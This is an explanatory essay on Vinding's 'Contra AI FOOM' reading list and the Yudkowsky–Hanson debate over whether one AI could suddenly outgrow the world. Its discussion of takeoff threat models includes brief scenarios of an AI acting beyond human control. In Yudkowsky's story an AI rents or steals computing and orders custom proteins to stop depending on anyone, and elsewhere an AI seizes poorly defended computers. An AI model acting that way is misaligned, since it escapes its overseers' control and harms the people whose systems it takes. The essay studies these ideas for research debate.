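# Magnus Vinding's "A Contra AI FOOM Reading List" and the case against sudden local AI takeoff

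## The sudden takeoff scenario and the list compiled against it

The philosopher Magnus Vinding published *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* on his website in December 2017 and last updated it in November 2023. It is a bibliography of essays, papers, talks and books with reasons to doubt that one artificial intelligence (AI) system will suddenly improve itself until it surpasses the rest of the world. Vinding writes mainly on ethics, and in 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. He makes his own case against a sudden takeoff in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*.

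In its strict sense, the slang term "foom" means a sudden local takeoff, in which one AI system or project improves so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world combined within days to months. Vinding and others also call this a "hard takeoff". LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a "soft takeoff" as one that would take years or decades.

### Good's argument

The scenario comes from a short passage by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and people would never need to invent anything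 again.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied an argument for why the process should repeat. Suppose humans build a machine more intelligent than any human. It is then a better designer than any human, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans could design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to that new machine and to each one after it.

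Chalmers then set the argument out in premises. There will be human-level AI; soon after, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, superintelligence, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he adds that some people would say days for the last step. Because the premises allow decades, someone could accept all of them and still reject foom.

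The repetition also doesn't determine how large each step is. The first machine might score 10 points above its designers on some scale of intelligence, the second 5 points above the first, and the third 2.5 points above the second. If the gains keep halving forever, every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

Suddenness therefore needs its own argument, and an old one concerns hardware. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work by human-level designers, and the designers themselves run on computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, and that physical limits would keep speed finite.

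### How much comes back

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, is the best-known defender of foom. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) turns Good's "unquestionably" into a question of how much an AI gains when it spends its cognitive work on making itself, or a successor, better at cognitive work. Yudkowsky calls this gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and he rests his case on it rather than on faster chips.

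Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi ran the pile at k = 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the example to show that the speed of growth depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on how much it yields. He says explicitly that uranium is not evidence about AI.

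He then describes three positions. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Each improvement requires exponentially more computing than the last, so an AI that puts in work w gets back only about log(w). If it adds that gain to its work, it gets log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more, and the sequence soon stops growing. A million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one.

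If k is a little above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". AIs add to growth much as clever people always have, and the economy speeds up, perhaps enormously, but no single AI contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes this rough view to the economist Robin Hanson, but warns that Hanson had not confirmed it.

Foom requires a k well above 1 and very short rounds. Because a new chip factory takes years to build, the AI has to find its gains in things it can change at once, such as its own code or computing time that it rents or steals. Yudkowsky compares an investment that pays a hundredfold in a year with one that pays a tenth of a per cent every hour. With returns reinvested every hour, the second grows more than six-thousandfold in a year. In his story, the AI improves in this way until it can predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom proteins from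 laboratories by email and uses them to build molecular machinery and much faster processors, after which it no longer depends on anyone.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are so large is human evolution. Natural selection is blind and wasteful, yet it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If steady outside pressure produced steady gains in intelligence, then a mind that applies its own growing intelligence to the same problem should improve at an accelerating rate. People have never been able to do this. They have used the gains from farming, science and computing for many things, but never to make their brains larger or their neurons faster. He adds that human thinking looks far from the best possible (most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads), so intelligence well above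 ours should be possible.

Steady progress by natural selection over millions of years is some evidence against the fizzle, but it's much weaker evidence about how much a programmer, human or artificial, gains from the next unit of effort. Yudkowsky partly concedes this weakness in the evolutionary argument. He grants that the fossil record is hard to quantify, and he writes elsewhere in the same paper that the problems that are hard for evolution need not be the ones that are hard for engineers.

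He does make a prediction that events could contradict. He expects a self-improving mind either to get stuck without outside help or to break through and improve explosively. He says the range between these outcomes, where a system improves itself slowly and steadily, "need not be wide".

### Speed and locality

Foom combines the claim that growth will be sudden with the claim that it will be local, meaning that the gains stay with one system or project. One claim could be true without the other.

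Human evolution is an example of an advance that was local but not sudden. Hominids took millions of years to pull away from chimpanzees, but chimpanzees got none of the benefit because hominid genes did not cross into their line. Yudkowsky, who gives this example, notes that hominids would not have pulled far ahead if the improvements had spread between the species.

Growth can be fast without being local, as in Hanson's forecast of an economy that runs on emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. He expects the world economy to double in between a month and a year, compared with about two decades now. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but many firms could share in the growth, trading with one another as they do now, without any one of them outgrowing the rest.

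Which of the two happens depends on whether improvements spread between projects. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3. China grew faster because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced, not because it was better at inventing. An AI takeoff would follow this pattern if there were many projects, if their designs were similar enough to swap parts, and if an innovation earned more when sold than when kept. It would look more like the hominid case if there were few projects, all secretive, with systems so different that one could not use another's improvements. A late spurt in ability could then make a seven-day lead impossible to close.

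The two claims are connected at the extreme. If some trick brought superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery, no rival would find it in the same five seconds. Yudkowsky does not think anything that extreme is plausible, but he expects a local takeoff mostly because he expects very large returns. An argument for small returns therefore weakens both claims, while an argument that knowledge spreads weakens only the claim that takeoff would be local and still allows a very fast, worldwide one. Yudkowsky partly conceded Hanson's point about sharing, because open-source chess programs had improved faster once their developers could copy one another.

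A shared takeoff is not necessarily gentle either. New algorithms would spread easily between machines but not into human brains, so people might end up, in Yudkowsky's comparison, like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital. A slower and more widely shared takeoff would, however, provide warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes having time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments, whereas a sudden takeoff would leave little time for either.

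### What is on the list

Vinding says he compiled the list to make objections to a hard takeoff easier to find. Widely publicised books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, make the case for a hard takeoff at full length. In his view, people who find the idea unconvincing tend to think other subjects are more important and write their books on those, so their objections end up in an essay or a few blog posts.

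Yudkowsky, on the other side of the debate, had noticed the same thing. He remarked in a footnote that he knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at great length, and he suspected a selection effect, since people who expect nothing interesting to happen see nothing worth writing a paper about. He also warned that a long defence can make a view look precarious, when rival views only seem simpler because nobody has yet worked through their difficulties. The same caution applies to counting entries on a reading list.

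Vinding arranges the list by author, without summaries. Hanson accounts for 39 of the 99 entries, or of 104 counting the five general books at the end. No one else has more than six, Vinding's own total, and most authors have one. Some of Hanson's entries overlap, because the list includes the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI published in 2013, and separately lists blog posts that the book reprints. Readers who find Hanson's economics unpersuasive will find a good part of the list unpersuasive for the same reason.

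The remaining entries include work by the growth economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones; the AI researchers François Chollet and Ben Goertzel; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson; and the philosophers David Thorstad and Nicholas Agar. Some are talks or interviews, and one or two are conference abstracts. The five general books, among them *The Knowledge Illusion* and *The Secret of Our Success*, are not about AI, but Vinding includes them as relevant background.

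Vinding does not agree with everything on the list, though he thinks every entry makes at least some good points. He singles out the psychologist Steven Pinker for some bad arguments that make scepticism about foom look ignorant. He also notes that some of the authors don't consider a hard takeoff extremely unlikely, only less likely than other outcomes.

The arrangement by author also hides that some of these people expect growth that is very fast by any ordinary standard, but spread across the economy. Hanson is the clearest case. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is another. He calls a takeoff "slow" if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year, which is slow only compared with foom. Eric Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a wide range of services rather than a single agent, fits more loosely. The list even includes Tim Tyler's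 *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*.

Others expect no explosion, local or global. Chollet argues this in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* and Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, while Theodore Modis goes further in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Vinding is closer to this camp. One of his own entries gives reasons not to expect a growth explosion, and the announced subjects of his interview with Docker (2021), *Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering*, included why AI progress is likely to be gradual and distributed.

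The two groups agree that no single project will suddenly outpace the rest of the world, but they disagree about nearly everything else. For example, an economy that began to double every year would fit Hanson's view but not Modis's. A few entries belong to neither group because they address different questions. Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* is about when the singularity might happen, and Pinker's *We're told to fear robots* is about why anyone expects machines to turn on us.

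### Where it went, and where it stops

The list's readers were mostly in or around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes risks from AI seriously. The movement's online forum, the EA Forum, has short reference pages on recurring topics. Its *AI risk skepticism* page recommends the list alongside an interview with Hanson, a talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel and a series by Thorstad. The list was added on 26 July 2022, according to the page's edit log, which begins in 2020.

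That page is a slightly odd place for the list, because it concerns doubts about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and a person can reject foom while fearing a slower catastrophe. The list would fit better under the thesis it disputes, but the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* page instead lists works by Bostrom and Chalmers and a survey of models by Anders Sandberg, and its *AI takeoff* page lists work by Christiano and a set of definitions by Matthew Barnett. In August 2022 the research group AI Impacts posted its own bibliography, Grace's *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI*, but it has five items, so Vinding's remained much fuller.

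The list was last updated in November 2023. James Fodor, who has two entries on it, has since published *Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030* in May 2025 ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence) and *Against Credulous AI Hype* in April 2026. Other sceptics have also published since the last update. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics offer no standard argument to answer. Parker Whitfill's forum post of June 2025 may matter more for the dispute over returns, because it estimates how far research labour can substitute for scarce computing power in AI research, which is the sort of number needed to answer Yudkowsky's question.

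Defenders of an explosion have also changed their case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concerns a century of technological progress compressed into a few years, which does not require one system to outpace everyone else. Some AI companies now plan to pursue recursive self-improvement, the use of a system's abilities to increase those same abilities. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have explicitly said they intend to use their models to develop the next ones.

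## Vinding's own argument: intelligence is spread across people and tools

The word "intelligence" can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, some of which IQ tests measure. It can also mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is how the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summed up about 70 definitions. In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024), Vinding calls for people to be clearer about which meaning they intend. He thinks people who argue for a sudden takeoff often switch from the first meaning to the second. They start with a machine that reasons better than any person and conclude that it would be better at achieving goals of every kind.

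In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the researcher Lukas Gloor, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. People might improve them more quickly, but they would have to start with the equipment they already had.

The ability to achieve goals therefore depends on many tools, and Vinding uses "tool" very broadly. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017), a review on Vinding's reading list, sorts these tools into kinds. Some are in the brain, such as the ability to recognise faces, and some are elsewhere in the body, such as vocal cords. Others include physical devices, the ideas and language that people pick up from one another, and the specialised economy, without which nobody could make a laptop or even a pencil. Vinding's phrase for this in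 *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017) is "tools all the way down". He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that sums up countless separate things, and nobody expects GDP to explode once it passes a certain level.

A machine could therefore surpass any one person without surpassing what people do together. To outgrow the rest of the world, it would need to replace the world's mines, factories and know-how or gain access to them, and trade would be the easiest way to gain access. This is mainly an argument against a local takeoff. It implies that a lone AI would need a great deal, but doesn't establish how long the AI would take to get it.

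### Intel and the next bottleneck

Vinding accepts that machines will help design better machines, and points out that they have done so for decades. His example, taken from the software engineer Ramez Naam, is Intel, whose engineers use computers to design the next generation of processors. Faster processors allow more sophisticated simulations and let software take over more of the engineers' design work, so Intel's products increase its own abilities. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that percentage growth at both Intel and Google was slowing as the companies got larger. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Vinding adds that even companies of this size are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on the rest of it.

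The Intel example shows that a feedback loop doesn't have to run away, but Yudkowsky would agree, since his "fizzle" is such a loop. The example is weaker evidence about a loop with no people in it. Intel's engineers didn't get faster as its computers did, and if the engineers set the pace, faster computers could help only to a limited extent. New chips also take years to develop, whereas Yudkowsky's AI begins by rewriting its own code.

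Vinding answers that other bottlenecks would then limit progress. He doubts that software engineers are by far the main limit now, but supposes for the sake of argument that they are, and that "a million times as many agents" suddenly start to write better software. They would soon run short of something else, such as hardware or energy. Getting more of either means expanding the whole economy, which nearly everyone is already working on. Vinding therefore reduces the question of whether intelligence can explode to the question of whether the economy can.

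The weak point is the word "soon". If better code made existing chips a hundred times as useful, AI capabilities would make a very large jump before a shortage of chips limited them. Vinding expects a smaller jump because, as he argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), software growth has so far depended largely on hardware growth.

### Chimpanzees and chess

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding argues that the common claim that advanced AI will be to us what we are to chimpanzees credits the individual brain with too much. Chimpanzees even have better working memory than people. He writes in the book that thirty humans without the knowledge and tools of earlier generations would rule the Earth about as little as thirty chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution has a similar basis to the chimpanzee comparison, since it treats the rise of humans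 as a measure of what better brains can achieve.

People differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, learn a great deal from one another and cooperate. Over thousands of years these abilities led to two things chimpanzees lack entirely: symbolic language, with the science it makes possible, and technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences. A species can go from no physics to physics only once, and after that it can only improve its physics. He also thinks future machines will not be incomprehensible to us in the way science is to chimpanzees, because we can already describe them using physics, economics and game theory.

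Vinding is right that nobody can invent language a second time, but there may be other steps of that size, and copying AIs may be one. Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that it takes about 20 years to raise and educate a worker, whereas a developer can train an AI once and then run it wherever there is enough computing power. Vinding's emphasis on culture can also count against him. If brains get their power from inherited knowledge, an AI has a great advantage over early humans. It starts with everything humanity has already learned, as Vadim Kosoy remarked in a comment on Sotala's review.

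Gloor and Tobias Baumann discussed another possibility in the conversation that Vinding answered in 2017, that humans crossed a threshold of intelligence beyond which they could gain all the benefits of culture, and that a similar threshold exists for self-improvement. Vinding replied that abilities lie along many axes. Some brilliant mathematicians are socially inept, for example, and progress tends to come when an advance in one area, such as materials, allows advances in another, such as energy. This makes a single threshold less likely, though several abilities could still reach useful levels at about the same time.

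Vinding uses chess to question another common picture, in which the village idiot and Einstein sit close together on a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond them. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict their results. A beginner starts at around 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated about 3600. On these figures, the best human is more than 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine. Computers needed more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to get from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

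The history of computer chess is decent evidence that human ability covers a wide range and that machines can take a long time to cross it, but poor evidence that there is little room above us. Elo ratings are based on game results, and a player 700 points behind can expect to score only about 1.5 per cent of the available points. In a contest for markets or power, such a gap would be decisive. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result, so ratings have to level off somewhere, and nobody has found a similar ceiling for engineering or persuasion. Vinding himself says that chess is a limited game that does not reflect all relevant abilities.

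DeepMind's program AlphaZero is a harder case for Vinding's argument, because it went from knowing only the rules of chess to superhuman play in less than 24 hours of practice. Vinding replies that this training relied on decades of work on hardware and algorithms. AlphaZero was clear progress but hardly a sudden leap. Vinding notes that it won 28 of its 100 games against a year-old version of the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72.

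### Two models of growth

In 2022 Vinding restated the dispute as one between two models of growth, which he describes as opposite ends of a spectrum. In Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological growth. Machines quite suddenly overtake people in the abilities that matter for growth, perhaps within months or weeks. AI systems then improve themselves, and the economy doubles in months or weeks, if not faster. Vinding places Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom near this end.

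In Model 2, cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many. Machines overtake people over many decades or even centuries, and growth continues roughly along existing trends. Recursive self-improvement occurs in this model too, but across civilisation's whole set of tools, and it has been under way for centuries. Vinding favours this model and puts Naam, Chollet and Modis near it. Hanson fits neither model well, since he expects explosive growth from a broad economy of AIs.

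The growth rates in Model 1 are easy to underestimate. An economy that doubles every two months is 2⁶ = 64 times as large after a year, which is growth of 6,300 per cent. If it doubled every week, it would grow about 4.5 quadrillion-fold in a year. Many economists use "explosive growth" to mean much slower rates. Erdil and Besiroglu set their threshold at 30 per cent a year, at which an economy takes about 2.6 years to double. Growth at that rate would mean Model 2 was seriously wrong, but it would still be far slower than in Model 1.

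Vinding's main evidence for Model 2 is that growth has slowed while machines have become more capable. Computers have been far better than people at calculation since about 1950, and they now do much of the work of designing new technology. If human cognition were the main bottleneck, growth should be rising by now. Instead, world economic growth fell from more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and according to Vinding, growth was faster at the end of every earlier run of three doublings than at the start.

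He finds a similar slowdown in hardware. The performance of the 500th fastest supercomputer grew exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010, when its growth began to slow. Growth in the fastest machine's performance began to slow around 2013. Vinding reported that by 2021 the 500 fastest supercomputers together had less computing power than the old trend predicted for the fastest one alone.

Vinding's other reason is physical limits. Electric pumps and motors are already about 90 per cent efficient, and the best solar panels are above 40 per cent. He estimates that most machines and sources of energy operate at 15 to 40 per cent of the physical maximum. A machine at 15 per cent can double its efficiency only twice, to 60 per cent, and one at 40 per cent can double it only once.

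Vinding calls each of these observations weak evidence and relies on them in combination. The point about efficiency is the weakest, and one commenter called its examples cherry-picked. Heat pumps in mild weather could in theory be more than seven times as efficient as they are, and crushing rock is only about 1 per cent efficient. Vinding replied that he had not meant his examples to represent all technologies.

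The supercomputer figures also leave out much of the hardware that now runs AI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If companies keep buying more chips, total capacity can grow quickly even as individual chips improve more slowly. That can't go on indefinitely, and *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that exponential growth in such inputs gets exponentially harder to sustain.

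### Could AIs do without people?

Vinding's case against a local takeoff relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig or read faces. He argues that an AI could not deduce this knowledge from a few principles, so it would have to learn it by trial and error or work with the people who have it.

Sotala finds this compelling, but less so than it would have been a few years earlier. Tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which AI was rapidly getting good at. By 2017 computers already outperformed people at recognising faces, and DeepMind's AI had improved power efficiency by 15 per cent at Google data centres that engineers had already optimised heavily. Businesses would also install sensors and reorganise themselves to suit AI, as Amazon had done in its warehouses, where goods are arranged in ways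 that make little intuitive sense to people. Much of the old know-how would then be obsolete, so machines would not need to learn it.

This reply removes a barrier, but it assumes that the removal is gradual. Sotala expects several decades of automation before AI matches people in general. During that time the knowledge would pass to many firms and systems, which is how Vinding expects progress to happen.

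Sotala's other reply is stronger. Even if no single AI could outgrow the world, a community of AIs might. They would begin by trading with people. But to a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as ours, a task that seemed to take another such mind an hour would seem to take a person a month and a half. The AIs would come to prefer one another's services, and eventually might have little use for people. Sotala takes the idea from J. Storrs Hall, who imagined an AI economy that grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

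Vinding argued in his 2017 response that a quick takeover need not become more likely as technology advances, because an AI's rivals would be more capable and it would have more technology to master. That is a reasonable point against a lone AI but a weak one against a community of AIs, since many of those capable rivals would be members of it. The better defence, which Sotala partly concedes, is that the speed advantage applies only to mental work. A commenter on the review added that slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff within minutes or days, and might stretch it over decades if progress depended on physical experiments.

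### More researchers and more factories

Commenters on Vinding's 2022 essay challenged him on growth. One accepted nearly all of Model 2, including many bottlenecks and gradual progress, but still expected an explosion. The argument is that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, but that this loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because money would buy more AIs, which would do more research.

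Vinding called this by far the most plausible way for growth to explode, and agreed that Model 2 does not rule it out. But he doubted that the hardware could keep up, because its growth has slowed. The commenter answered that chips need not get much better if there are far more factories making them and far more mines supplying the factories. Vinding replied that growth through scale alone is expensive. Past growth relied on rising efficiency, and without it each further expansion costs more than people are used to paying.

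They also disagreed about whether present trends can predict future growth. Vinding noted that the number of robots in use grows by about 12 per cent a year and that the ideas produced per person have been declining. He argued that if robots became the working population and the decline continued, growth would stay below 12 per cent. The commenter thought this was like predicting the spread of fusion power from the number of fusion plants built before fusion was cheap, because the use of a new technology can jump once it overtakes an old one. Vinding replied that there is no jump if machines overtake people one task at a time, as they have for decades.

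Much therefore depends on whether AI remains a collection of better tools or becomes a general substitute for workers. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that a substitute would be different because investment can produce more machines and energy but cannot quickly produce more people. Computers and electricity did not remove that limit, so their failure to speed up growth is a poor guide to the effects of a technology that does.

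The same theory weakens Vinding's evidence from declining growth. It predicts that growth slows when population growth slows, as happened in the late twentieth century, and that growth explodes once AI can substitute for labour. Even if ideas get harder to find at the rate existing estimates suggest, the theory still predicts accelerating growth as long as a 1 per cent increase in every input that investment can expand raises output by at least about 0.68 per cent. Both accounts predict the slowdown since the 1960s, so it is little help in deciding between them.

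### Large jumps despite bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu also examine what happens if bottlenecks remain. They imagine an economy made up of many tasks that depend on one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. Suppose AI performs three quarters of the tasks in practically unlimited quantity and people must still do the remaining quarter. Under a pessimistic assumption about how much shortages limit output, automating those tasks only doubles total output by itself. But the workers and equipment no longer needed for them can move to the remaining quarter, giving each task there four times as much of both, and the total increase is then eightfold. If only a tenth of the tasks still needed people, output would rise about 32-fold.

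These are one-time gains, and their effect on growth depends on how quickly they arrive. An eightfold rise comes to about 30 per cent a year if spread over eight years, but little more than 5 per cent if spread over 40, which is roughly the growth rate of the 1960s. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument shakier than their others, partly because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

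Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that land or energy would stop growth early. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. These figures are evidence against the claim that physical limits are close, but Vinding is also concerned with how fast anyone can build the equipment to use what is available. The best precedent Erdil and Besiroglu offer for that is China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and at times reached about 15. They set the threshold for explosive growth at twice that peak, and think the world is about as likely as not to cross it this century if AI comes to match human workers. An economy that doubles every two months would grow about 400 times as fast as China did at its peak.

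## Hanson and the other authors on the list

Robin Hanson forecasts an economy that doubles within months. He bases this on the few earlier jumps in the world's growth rate, especially those that came with farming and industry. Many firms and countries shared the gains from those jumps, and he expects them to share the gains from the next one too.

### Many small improvements

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the argument Hanson and Yudkowsky had on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help improve one another. The company plans to keep its improvements secret and apply them to its own tools until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

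The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better and better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team first showed the public the mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in an important technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

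Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's tools made people more productive but didn't redesign them. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't refute the point about small insights.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the theory. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when competitors trade, use common standards or learn one another's secrets. For example, our form of life seems to have wiped out any others that existed on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread, which Hanson thinks happened mainly because information leaked. Yudkowsky accepted every factor, so they disagreed about which would matter most for AI.

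Hanson's main argument is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. His post *How Different AGI Software?* compares firms with nations. A small secret team can do well for a firm because one invention can transform a product. A nation combines the work of many teams, so no single invention matters as much. A nation that stopped exchanging ideas with others would mostly hurt itself. Hanson expects the development of human-level AI to resemble the growth of a nation, because such an AI would need to be competent at nearly every mental task in the economy.

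In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson made the same argument about software. A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, and a much better innovator needs better versions of most of them. He asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve them faster than everyone else put together. If better software makes software easier to write, it does so outside the project too. He compared the idea of a local takeoff to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the city with it.

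Hanson had parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2011 by replacing "intelligence" with "betterness". In his version, someone discovers a theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve themselves and the theory, and ends up ruling the world. He meant that "intelligence", too, is a name for many separate abilities. One critic answered that better tea and better cars have nothing in common, while different kinds of thinking may well share a mechanism. Hanson and Hanania (2023), in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, discuss a related argument, that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and improve only slowly.

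AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives some of Hanson's evidence. Measured by citations, academic progress isn't lumpy in any field, and studies of innovation find that most innovation consists of small things. But citations measure the attention a paper gets, not what a technology can do. A local takeoff would also require only one enormous lump. Hanson allows for this. He doesn't put the chance of foom at zero and says only that it has had too much attention for its importance.

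His question about innovation also leaves out theft. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson included this possibility in his later book *The Age of Em*. In a passage that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson describes one small team becoming vastly better than the rest of the world at some combination of stealing and innovating. The rest of the world, including its other AIs, would try to protect itself, but the spread of ideas through trade wouldn't help it prevent theft.

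### The human brain and AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thinks economic history is a poor guide to AI takeoff because the process that produced the improvements hardly changed. Most products of natural selection, such as cats, did not improve natural selection itself. A few did, such as sexual reproduction, and evolution then sped up. Likewise, science and writing left the human brain as it was. In his view, an AI that could redesign all of its own thinking would be the first innovator with no such fixed part.

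Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's estimate that the economy might come to double every month. He argued that one figure could not be right for every case, because drugs that each added five IQ points might shorten the doubling time to seven years, while a self-improving superintelligence could shorten it to far less than a month. Hanson answered that his estimate covered all the possibilities combined and didn't assume that each would have the same effect. He added that social scientists had spent decades testing his concepts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested. But economists have never observed an innovator that redesigns itself, so their concepts are also untested on this case.

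Yudkowsky sees the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that a better basic design, or "architecture", can matter a great deal. Hanson called the difference a one-time gain that came from letting people accumulate culture. In nine years of AI research, he had also never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reopened the argument in 2017. It learned Go without any human games, had a simpler design than its predecessors, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson. He argued that the program did better without the accumulated human knowledge that was supposed to be hard to replace, and that a single laboratory had pulled ahead without needing parts from a market of specialists. He wrote that he would have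 lost money betting against progress this fast.

Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or making predictions by linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. Broadly capable systems combine many such tools in complicated ways, and he doubted that any single addition would be the last one needed.

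The program is decent evidence against Hanson's view of architecture, at least where practice is readily available and the rules are fixed. It is weaker evidence of a sudden break in progress. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and the first AlphaGo was 4 to 5 stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. The steeper gains came later. Hanson also said that a dataset of software projects could change his mind if it showed that some kinds of AI produced unusually large and general gains.

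### Services and near misses

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes an AI economy with no dominant system. Separate services, often from different firms, translate, plan, write software and test other systems. Learning a task is a different service from performing it, so AI can speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, explains that his own argument is about the size of innovations, while Drexler's is about the range of tasks one system has to cover.

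The AI researcher Rohin Shah expects unified agents to win eventually. In computer vision and language processing, a single network trained on the whole task has tended to beat a system of separately designed parts. Hanson answers with the economics of firms, which usually buy what they don't need to coordinate closely. Most firms stay far smaller than the few giants that Marx and Engels expected to form when the monopolists of each industry merged. This is only a partial answer, because we can learn little from the sizes of firms about how to build the best neural network. Even if Shah is right, several companies could each have a unified agent.

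Paul Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, with growth and military power almost as great as its successor's. Gradual progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope. In Tom Davidson's model, which that article discusses, AI goes from 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

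Christiano's reasoning depends on people wanting slightly worse versions of a powerful AI. Few teams competed seriously at Go, which may be why one of them could advance so quickly. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each partial success. But they might neglect an ability that is worth little until it is nearly complete, and whoever finished it first could get a large and sudden advantage.

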